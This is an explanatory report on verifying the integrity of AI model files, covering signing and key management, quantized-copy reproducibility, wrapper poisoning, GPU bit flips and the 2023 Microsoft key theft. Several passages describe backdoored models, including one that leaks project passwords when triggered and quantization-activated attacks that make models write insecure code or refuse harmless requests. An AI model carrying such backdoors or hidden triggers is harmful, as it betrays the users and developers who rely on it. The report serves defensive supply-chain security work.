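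The signature doesn't have to cover everything in the folder. The tool skips files belonging to git, the version-control system that Hugging Face uses, and the verification command in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explicitly ignores `.git` and `.gitattributes`. Anyone can change an ignored file without causing verification to fail. This hardly matters for git's own records, since a program that loads the model has no reason to read them, but it would matter a great deal if the ignored files included the model's settings or any code shipped with it. The person verifying can also choose which files to ignore, so a careless command can leave files unchecked even if the original signature covered them.

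Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) calls partial signing common practice and describes an attack that works through the unsigned templates. Signing and checking the whole release would have prevented this attack.

### Where the signing key comes from

OMS doesn't prescribe a type of key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way for companies to adopt the standard without changing how they manage keys.

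| Option | What the signer has to protect | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key file | The right public key |
| Company certificate | A private key file | The certificate authority's root certificate |
| Key in an HSM or USB security key | The device and its PIN | The matching public key or root certificate |
| Sigstore "keyless" signing | A login account | The signer's login identity and the login provider |

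A bare key is the simplest option, but it carries no name, so the publisher has to tell every user which public key to trust. A company certificate solves that for users who already trust the company's certificate authority. Both leave a private key file that a thief could copy. An HSM largely avoids that, and the verifier sees no difference. The tool works with such devices through PKCS #11, a standard interface, and requires an elliptic-curve key on one of three NIST curves. (If cryptographers ever have to retire those curves, publishers will need new keys and new signatures for every model they still support.)

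OpenSSF recommends the fourth option, Sigstore, a free service that open-source projects already use to sign software. "Keyless" is a slightly misleading name. There is a key, but it exists only briefly:

1. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated build system can use its own identity instead.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the login identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
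3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not edit.
4. The program discards the private key and stores the certificate in the signature file, with proof that the log contains the entry.

A user who checks the model a year later will find that the certificate expired long ago, but the timestamp in the log entry shows that the signer signed the model while the certificate was valid.

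Maruseac's main argument for this method is that signers no longer have to protect a long-lived key or work out what to do if it leaks. Signers must still protect the login account, because whoever controls it can sign in its name.

The log is meant to deal with that problem. It makes each signature visible, so the company can react if somebody is watching for its name. But an insider with access to the right account can still get a valid certificate and produce a valid signature, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in claiming that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The tool's documentation is more careful and tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected entries. In October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a program to do so. A company that doesn't want a public record of its signing can run a private copy of Sigstore,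 but then outsiders can't watch the log for it.

### The verifier has to know whom to expect

In the toy example, the attacker's last option was to sign the altered model with another key. With Sigstore, this takes only a free account and a few minutes. If the verifier accepts any signer's name it finds in the signature file, the attacker's model passes verification.

The verification command therefore requires the user to enter both the expected identity and the login provider, because the same account name may belong to different people at different providers. The tool has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because its developers saw no sensible default for whom to trust.

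The user has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the download. IBM publishes the identity for its Granite models, an ibm.com address, on its own website. An intruder who took over IBM's Hugging Face account could replace the weights and the signature file, but the new signature would show the wrong identity. The intruder could also rewrite the instructions on the Hugging Face page, which would fool anyone who copied the command from there.

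NVIDIA's arrangement is a little weaker in this respect. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the web address of NGC, the catalogue that also distributes the models. Someone who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had saved the earlier certificate would notice.

Users can easily misread a signature even when the signer's identity is correct. NVIDIA's announcement gives the example of a 131 GB Llama 3.1 model with a "Signed" badge. Meta made Llama, but the signature is NVIDIA's. It shows that NVIDIA published these files, and the user still has to trust that NVIDIA got them from Meta unaltered.

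Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried signing models automatically as users upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub obtains a Sigstore certificate in the uploader's name and signs the model in the background. This is convenient and makes it harder for a stranger to pass as Meta. However, it protects the files only from the upload onwards, so if somebody altered them between training and upload, the hub signs the altered version. The hub also vouches for its users' identities, so an intruder who controls the hub might be able to sign as any of them. Signing at the end of training, as the project recommends, leaves less time for files to be altered before they are signed.

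A signature also doesn't show that a model is the latest version. A mirror could keep offering an old release with a known flaw, and the developer's original signature on it would still pass verification.

### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi measured about 9 milliseconds to sign a 558-byte statement. Hashing the weights takes nearly all the time, because the verifier has to read every byte.

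They found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. Their copy was about 8.6 GB, so the slowest algorithm processed roughly 330 MB a second. At that speed, the 140 GB model from the encryption example would take about seven minutes. SHA-256 is usually faster because recent Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it.

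Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes. They also estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, takes 50 to 100 hours. That works out at 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, or 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB. The time for a 100 GB model is therefore somewhere between half a minute and several minutes, depending on the processor and on whether the software hashes several files at once.

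Hashing the model while downloading it often makes this delay negligible. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured model delivery times to servers running KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. Downloading 140 GB from cloud storage took 40.7 minutes, or about 57 MB a second, and a processor can hash much faster than that. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterward added up to 53%.

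When the server already has a copy of the model, verifying the files can take longer than starting the model. A new instance of the same 140 GB model started in 11.7 seconds from a local cache. Hashing the cached files at 2 GB a second before each start would add 70 seconds. If the operator skipped the check, the server might load files that someone had altered since the last one.

Two designs from October 2025 move the hashing to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file in order, because each step uses the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at the same time. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the results in pairs and repeating this until a single hash remains. Changing any block changes the final hash.

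GPU software tends to scatter a model's layers across memory. The simplest version of Sentry copies them into one continuous stretch before hashing them, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself. A better version hashes the layers where they are, and for GPT2-XL it needed only 54 MB of extra memory. It ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, for which the CPU had no special instructions. With SHA-256, the more common choice, it was at most 30 times as fast on the main test machine and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre chip.

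These are large gains, but GPT2-XL was the biggest model tested, and a current model may be spread across many GPUs. Sentry's hash differs from a file's plain SHA-256 hash, so the signer and verifier must both use its method. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory, where an HSM no longer protects it.

Sentry can also check training data. It adds up the hashes of the examples as they reach the GPU, using a type of sum that doesn't depend on their order, so the check still works when the training program shuffles them. The total is complete only after one full pass through the dataset. If it didn't match, the developer would know to discard the run, but the model would already have trained on the bad data.

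Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel Labs, designed a similar system for Intel's GPUs. If a model is larger than the GPU's memory, the system reads it in chunks and builds the Merkle tree from them. They write that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible. They also give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can apply only to data already in GPU memory. By their own figures, the connection between main memory and the GPU carries 32 GB a second, so 100 GB needs at least three seconds to reach the GPU.

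They propose hashing the weights in the GPU's memory for security as well as speed. If the CPU checks a file and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could alter it on the way. Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU would detect the change. Their design would also have the hardware attest that the check took place, but this depends on TDX Connect, an Intel feature they describe as still to come.

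### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to offer signatures. Its announcement doesn't give the number of models. IBM signed all the Granite 4.0 models it released on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. Red Hat, which IBM owns, offers the signing tool to its customers as a preview. PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) dates version 1.0.1 to 27 April 2026.

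These publishers account for a very small share of downloadable models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counts about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face alone. There seems to be no published count of how many have an OMS signature. The available figures are for an older method, in which a user signs each commit (a set of changes to a model's files) in git. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had used them.

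Those signatures were of limited use anyway. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) tried to check them, Hugging Face did not show its users' public keys and few of the keys were on public key servers, so the study had to rely on the "verified" mark on Hugging Face's own site. That mark shows only that Hugging Face considers the signature valid, which is little help against someone who has broken into Hugging Face.

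The low numbers from 2023 suggest that most people won't sign models if it takes extra effort, which is the argument for signing them automatically at upload. The numbers are weak evidence about OMS, which didn't exist then.

Signature checking is less developed than signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that verification was still manual when a server downloads a model. Red Hat ships a tool that can check models on servers using Kubernetes, the system KServe runs on, but it works only after the files have arrived, and an administrator has to mark which programs it should cover. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe's download step, so that a model with a bad signature would never start. The project was still reviewing the proposal. Even this would check the files only once, so another program with access to the same storage could change them afterwards.

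Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch, which many developers use to load models, will eventually reject any model whose signature fails verification, though in July 2026 he described this as a possibility. It would probably do more to protect users than any hub's badge, since it would cover people who have never heard of OMS.

In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI, a group of more than 40 companies, approved recommendations that go beyond signing the finished files. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), an organisation should first sign its models, then link the signatures so that others can trace a model back through earlier versions, and finally add signed claims and rules that software can enforce. The signatures from NVIDIA and IBM correspond to the first step.

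### Authentic and safe are different things

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that they tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior," which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published before testing how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, they advise the company to record its integrity as an open risk.

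The order makes sense because a company could read a developer's safety tests and then download a different version of the model from a mirror. The developer's tests would not apply to that copy, and the company's own tests could not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour designed to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Recent experiments show how easily someone could make such a copy. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A change that small could easily escape testing, but a hash check would detect it. If the original developer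 had signed the model, a user who checked for that developer's signature would reject either copy.

As with poisoned data, the signature would not help if the backdoor was already in the model when the developer signed it. An insider like the one at ByteDance could have put it there during training, or the developer could have planted it deliberately. Researchers at the security company F5, also quoted by Help Net Security, point out that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, so users have little chance of discovering a backdoor.

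Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In the SolarWinds attack, which Pearcy (2025) cites in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, malicious code went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy recommends scanning models as well as signing them. HiddenLayer, which published the article, sells a scanner, but the advice is reasonable, if limited. A scanner can find malicious code in a model file, but a backdoor in the weights consists of slightly different numbers, and ProjectDiscovery warned that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect one.

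A valid signature does give users someone to hold responsible. If a signed model turns out to have a backdoor, the signature shows which publisher released it, and every user can check whether they have the same files. But the signature covers only those exact files, and many people run a smaller, quantized copy made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the maker of such a copy can sign it too, but that this signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

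## When the model that runs is not the model that was signed

Many people who run open models on their own computers load a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, instead of the files the developer signed. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight but about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Many of these copies are in GGUF, a single-file format for the program llama.cpp and for Ollama, a popular tool that uses llama.cpp. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable Ollama installations.

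Volunteers and model library operators make many of the quantized copies. Quantization changes the weight data, so a copy's hash can't match the one in the developer's manifest. The developer's signature remains valid for the original, but someone who has only the copy can't use it to verify that copy.

A signature on the copy identifies only its maker, who could have planted a backdoor while quantizing the model. Liu and Tsai argue that to tie a copy to the signed original, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the results. (Attestation of the program that made the copy is another option.)

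### Rebuilding a quantized file

Linux developers already do this with ordinary programs. In continuous tests of one release of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96% of packages come out byte-for-byte identical when volunteers rebuild them from source.

Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many quantized models an outsider could check this way. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably a common 4-bit version, and looked for four things:

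- the full-precision weights
- the version of the program that quantized them
- the importance matrix, if the maker used one (statistics from running the model on sample text, which help the program decide where rounding errors matter most)
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program

None of the 198 files had all four. For 148 of them, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the version and environment were missing. That figure is generous because it includes weights in the repository of the model's declared parent, which may differ from a fine-tuned version. The number fell to 111 when only full-precision weights in the file's own repository were counted.

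The score of zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed on the file's metadata alone. Publishers could have put the details on the model's web page, but only 19 pages listed the llama.cpp release, and none listed the compiler, target processor or arithmetic settings. An outsider can sometimes work out the missing details.

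Liu and Tsai tried this on eight files from four repositories by the uploader bartowski, who discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, which lacked two settings, they reproduced one file. The first missing setting was the format of each tensor (a table of weights within the model). The label Q4_K_M doesn't show that bartowski had stored some tensors with more bits than the standard recipe for this nominally 4-bit format. Liu and Tsai could read these choices from the finished file's header. The second setting controls how the compiler handles arithmetic. With both settings, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 machine (Intel or AMD processors) and five on arm64 (which Apple uses).

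| File | Matching tensors, model page only (x86) | With both settings (x86) | With both settings (arm64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 at best | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 |
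| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All 339 | All | All |

The two 8-bit files that narrowly failed on arm64 contained the right numbers. Some blocks of zeros had different bytes but still decoded to zero. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file was a real failure. Bartowski had made it with an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it.

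The comparison covered only the weight data, because llama.cpp also writes the importance matrix's file path on the maker's computer into the header. A hash of the whole file would therefore have differed even if the weights were identical.

The importance matrix is harder to recover than the two settings. Liu and Tsai ran one model on the sample text bartowski had used, but all 186 entries in the resulting matrix differed from bartowski's, typically by about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own matrix, 141 of its 335 tensors changed, so the maker has to publish the matrix itself.

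### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The 4-bit GGUF formats divide weights into small blocks. They store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15 and give each block a scale. Multiplying the number by the scale gives roughly the original weight, though some formats also add an offset. The quantization program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

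Calculating that error takes many steps of the form a × b + c. An x86 program built for older processors rounds the product, adds c and rounds again. Many newer processors can do both operations at once and round only at the end. The results can differ slightly, as a calculation with three significant digits shows:

- Rounding twice: 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 leaves 0.
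- Rounding once: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001.

Both methods are legitimate, but if two scales are almost equally good, a difference this small can determine which one the program keeps, and that can change the stored numbers throughout the block. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the compiler combined the two operations by default on arm64 but not on x86.

When they told the compiler not to combine them, all four formats they tested were identical on both machines. The model's quality hardly changed. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

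Unless both copies are built with the same compiler setting, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and whoever quantizes the model can hide changes among the differences the compiler causes. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit copy, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a stored number by one step moved the weight about 20 times as far, so Liu and Tsai could often detect tampering by counting the larger changes. But a verifier who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate the largest difference that an untampered build might produce. That left room for about 2 million randomly placed edits, or about 200,000 if the verifier knew which two environments to compare.

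Carefully chosen edits can be much smaller. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edits stayed below the thresholds of all three of their statistical tests. A similar attempt with "two plus two equals" failed, but the first result shows that the tests can't replace an exact comparison.

Checking a random sample of blocks isn't a good substitute either. If m of a file's N blocks have been altered and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of missing every altered block is at most e^(−km/N). A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks have been altered, checking about 810,000, or 3% of the file, is enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one block has been altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance of catching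 it. The verifier would also have to download all 14 GB of the original to confirm its hash, so rebuilding the whole copy makes more sense.

### A manifest for the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. It would include:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the recipe for each tensor
- the hash of the exact importance matrix
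- the quantizing program's version and build settings
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and post signed results to a transparency log. Users could then look up whether a copy had matched instead of rebuilding it themselves. The tool ggufpacker already records the inputs and checks rebuilds for the files it packages. None of the signing and provenance standards Liu and Tsai examined requires a record of both the importance matrix and the build environment.

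The maker of a copy often also supplies the "original", which is the developer's files converted to full-precision GGUF. To link the copy to the weights the developer signed, someone has to repeat that conversion too. Liu and Tsai repeated it for one model and got exactly the same file.

The proposal would work best for new copies, because the maker of an old one may no longer know which compiler or machine was used, and the failed Qwen2.5-7B rebuild suggests that guessing won't always work.

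### Faithful copies can still be bad

If the original model contains a backdoor, a copy made without tampering will probably contain it too. A developer can also prepare an original that seems harmless at full precision but behaves maliciously after ordinary quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such attack on GGUF. Safety tests on the signed original could therefore miss the malicious behavior, and an exact rebuild of the quantized model would reproduce it.

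Egashira's team tested the attack on three models and nine GGUF formats. They reported effects of 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the team's public code on a small model and did not get a working attack. They also warn that a quantizer could choose a harmful importance matrix. The manifest would identify the matrix, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was safe.

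A faithful copy may also fail to work. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks and found seven that solved at most six. An earlier version of the study had blamed defective conversion for some of these failures. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the files from the original weights, without an importance matrix, and every tensor matched, so the files had been converted exactly as the recipe specified and the recipe was at fault. Adding an importance matrix raised the scores of three of the four failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. Ollama's library still offered all five files unchanged in October 2026.

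Two files from a Hugging Face uploader failed for another reason. Their weights were fine, but they had no chat template, the text pattern that formats a user's message the way the model learned in training. When Patodiya supplied the correct template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101.

### Companion files outside the signature

A missing template can severely degrade a model's output, and someone who alters the files around a model can change what its users see. Most applications put a model inside a wrapper, which is code that arranges the prompt and formats the answer according to a settings file. Developers often copy these files from a public demo, even when they get the weights from a source they trust.

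*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tested an attack that changes both the wrapper and its settings. The altered behavior appears only when the two files fit together, so it is harder to find by inspecting either one alone. The wrapper edits the answer after the model has written it. For safety, the experiments used harmless changes such as a visible banner, but a real attacker could reorder recommendations or reword a warning.

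Across fifteen models, the change appeared in 90% to 100% of outputs when there was no defense. With partial signing, in which the signature covers files such as the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it appeared in 73% to 82%. This modest improvement is hard to explain, because the paper attributes rates below 100% to the way programs displayed, parsed or filtered the outputs, and checking a signature on other files shouldn't affect any of those. It would be safer to assume that partial signing gives no protection against this attack.

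An accuracy test that extracts only the answer could miss the added text, because the models' underlying answers were nearly as accurate as before on most benchmarks. Uploading the demo application to Hugging Face also didn't trigger a security warning.

The paper concludes that the attack is impossible "by construction" if the publisher signs the weights, wrapper and settings together and the user's software checks all of them when the model runs. This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than an experiment, but it holds as long as the user also checks who signed the bundle.

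Complete signing is awkward for developers who adapt a demo, because their own edits break the original signature. The paper suggests that they approve a version of the wrapper and have a small filter check before each answer that the wrapper's hash matches the approved version. In a controlled test, the filter blocked the altered wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the response time. However, the filter will always accept a malicious wrapper that the developer has approved.

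### Weights that change in memory

After the user has checked every file and the model has started, its weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks. Another program on the same GPU may be able to alter them there without permission to write to that memory.

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. If a program repeatedly reads one row of a chip, charge can leak from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, which is popular in workstations and available in the cloud. Their attacker shares the GPU with the victim and repeatedly reads memory close to the victim's weights.

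The attackers found only eight bits that they could flip, but one was enough to ruin a model. The models they attacked stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One number that large can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

The accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% after one such bit flip. The accuracy of four other image models also fell below 0.2%. These were the worst results from 50 attempts, each aimed at a different weight, but the average loss already exceeded 99% of the original accuracy after eight attempts. The damage depended on the bit's position, and flipping one of the less important bits lowered ResNet50's accuracy only to 80.24%.

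An operator would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong. A hidden backdoor would be worse. Researchers had already used bit flips in ordinary memory to plant backdoors in models, but the GPUHammer experiment did not include such an attack.

The main defense in 2025 was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. On the A6000, ECC used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. The experiment relied on ECC being off, which was the default. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the A100, a data-center GPU with a different type of memory, and couldn't determine why.

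Three research teams then showed in quick succession that bit flips could give an attacker control of the whole computer, but turning on ECC still stopped these attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor*, presented in November, that flips could also defeat ECC's correction. On the A6000, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. With so many flips, some fall too close together for ECC to correct. Across four types of NVIDIA workstation GPU, the team found 387 pairs of flips that ECC could detect but not repair, and two groups of three that could get past ECC and leave wrong data in memory.

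With ECC on, the team still caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stops the GPU until someone resets it, and recovery in the cloud can take up to 20 minutes. The team also showed that an attacker could take full control of the computer with ECC on, which is more serious than the crashes because the attacker could then read the weights or disable the software that checks them.

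ECC is still worth using because it corrects single-bit flips, which are nearly all of the flips, but it is no longer enough on these cards. All four use GDDR6 memory, and the team didn't test data-centre GPUs such as the H100. Operators can avoid much of the risk by not running strangers' programs on the same GPU as a valuable model. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode enforces this by giving the whole GPU to one customer.

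Operators could also repeat the hash check while the model is running, using a system like Gan and Ghodsi's that hashes weights in GPU memory. If a bit in the weights had flipped, the hash would no longer match, and reloading the signed file would restore the original weights. But the model would keep answering with the altered weights until the next check.

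## Stolen keys and credentials: Microsoft in 2023, Hugging Face in 2026

Anyone who checks a signed model assumes that only the publisher can use the publisher's private key. A thief who has the key can forge signatures that pass the same checks as real ones. There seems to be no public case of a stolen model-signing key, so the best evidence comes from the theft of a Microsoft key that signed logins.

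### A key that stayed valid too long

When someone logs in to an online service, its identity system often issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user. Other programs, such as a mail server, check the signature and let the user in without asking for a password again. Anyone who has the private key used to sign tokens can make one for any user the key covers.

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using forged tokens to read other people's email. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel, linked the group to the Chinese government. The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It downloaded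 about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But its identity system for consumer accounts was more than 20 years old and had no automatic way to replace keys. Staff replaced them by hand, infrequently, until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active.

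The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Companies and government agencies had a separate identity system with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up one address where programs could look up the public keys of both systems, but it hadn't adequately updated its token-checking code libraries to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for government mailboxes. The signatures were mathematically valid, but the software didn't check whether the key was authorised for the account. Anyone holding the key could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

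The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a licence that included detailed mailbox logs, and its security staff had written an alert rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access. The rule had given false alarms before, but when it went off on 16 June the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Few if any of the other victims had those logs, and Microsoft couldn't supply them for past activity.

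Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June it realised that the tokens carried signatures from the 2016 key. (The Board gives 24 June as the date Microsoft revoked the key, two days before the date it gives for this discovery.)

Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. The company soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, or whether it had taken others.

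### The life of a signing key

Ideally, a signing key is generated inside an HSM, so that no readable copy ever exists outside one. Microsoft's leading theory is still that operational errors let the key leave its secure signing environment. If so, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would not have been in the server's memory when the server crashed.

As with wrapping keys, though, keeping a signing key in an HSM prevents copying but not misuse. An intruder who controls a program authorised to use the HSM can get a malicious model signed until the owner shuts off access. A login system has to sign tokens automatically at all hours, but a model publisher may have only a few releases a month and can require two people to approve each signature. The approvers should calculate the model's hash on a separate machine, since a compromised server could show them one hash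 and send another to the HSM.

A key should also have a limited scope. A publisher could use one key for models, another for datasets and a third for software, so that one stolen key doesn't compromise all three. But the limit works only if the verifier enforces it. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and organisations, but its own mail service didn't distinguish between them.

Rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a company replaces its key every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. Rotation might have made the Microsoft theft harmless. The crash that Microsoft suspects exposed the key happened in April 2021, a month after the key was due to be retired, so the thieves would have obtained a key that no longer worked. Rotation does little good if the thief still has access to the system and can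 take the new key too.

Revoking a key means telling verifiers to stop trusting it before it is due to expire. This was fairly easy for Microsoft because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. It invalidated the key and cleared stored copies of related data, and legitimate users could just log in again. Revocation also helped the investigation because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the old key. Any new signature from that key had to be a forgery, and Storm-0558 kept trying to make them.

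To recover, the owner has to issue new keys and find out how the thief got the old one. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys too, using systems it considered safer. But it didn't know how the theft had happened, so it couldn't be sure the same method wouldn't work again. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered this far more serious than the loss of the key itself.

### If a model publisher loses its key

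A thief with a publisher's signing key could sign an altered copy of the publisher's latest model, or a new model, in the publisher's name. The thief would still have to get people to download it, for example by taking over the publisher's account on a hub or setting up a mirror. Models the publisher has already signed don't change, and their hashes still match. But users can no longer tell from a signature alone whether the publisher or the thief signed a model.

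Revocation is much harder than it was for Microsoft, since the people who check the signatures are strangers, some of whom saved the public key years ago and may work offline. A certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but the user's software has to consult it. Revoking the key outright would also invalidate the signatures on all the good models. (Retiring a key on schedule is different: the publisher destroys the private key, and users keep the public key to check old releases.)

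Trusted timestamps let a publisher revoke a key from a certain date onwards. After signing a model, the publisher sends a hash of the signature to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. If the publisher's key is later stolen, users accept only signatures timestamped before the theft. A thief who sets a computer's clock back still can't get an honest timestamp service to certify a past time.

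Suppose a thief copies a key on 10 March and the publisher finds out on 1 June:

| Model | Who signed it | Trusted timestamp | Signature alone | With a cut-off of 10 March | Log compared with release records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Publisher | 5 February | Valid | Accepted | Genuine |
| B | Publisher | 20 April | Valid | Rejected | Genuine |
| C | Thief | 2 May | Valid | Rejected | Forged |
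| D | Thief, with the clock set to January | 15 June | Valid | Rejected | Forged |

Model B is genuine but was signed after the cut-off, so the publisher has to sign it again with a new key. Choosing the cut-off date is a bigger problem. A publisher that doesn't know when its key was stolen, as Microsoft didn't, might have to use the day it created the key, which would rule out every model it had signed with that key.

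A transparency log works even when nobody knows when the key was stolen. If users accept only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to publish every forgery there. The publisher can compare the entries with its own release records and announce which ones are genuine. This works only if somebody watches the log and the thief can't edit the release records.

Microsoft could have made a similar comparison with its tokens. The Board concluded that the company could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way its system generated them.

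### Keyless signing and stolen logins

Sigstore's keyless method leaves no long-lived key for an intruder to steal. It also supplies the log entry and trusted timestamp that a publisher with its own key has to arrange separately.

With Sigstore, the risk moves to the login account, and Storm-0558 suggests that an account can be compromised through its login provider as well as through a careless employee. Sigstore accepts Microsoft logins, which Storm-0558 could forge. According to the Board, the stolen key could also have worked on outside applications that relied on Microsoft's identity service, if they accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens badly. Nothing indicates that anyone tried this against Sigstore, and it may not have worked. Still, stealing a login provider's key could put many publishers at risk at once, whereas stealing a publisher's own signing key affects only that publisher.

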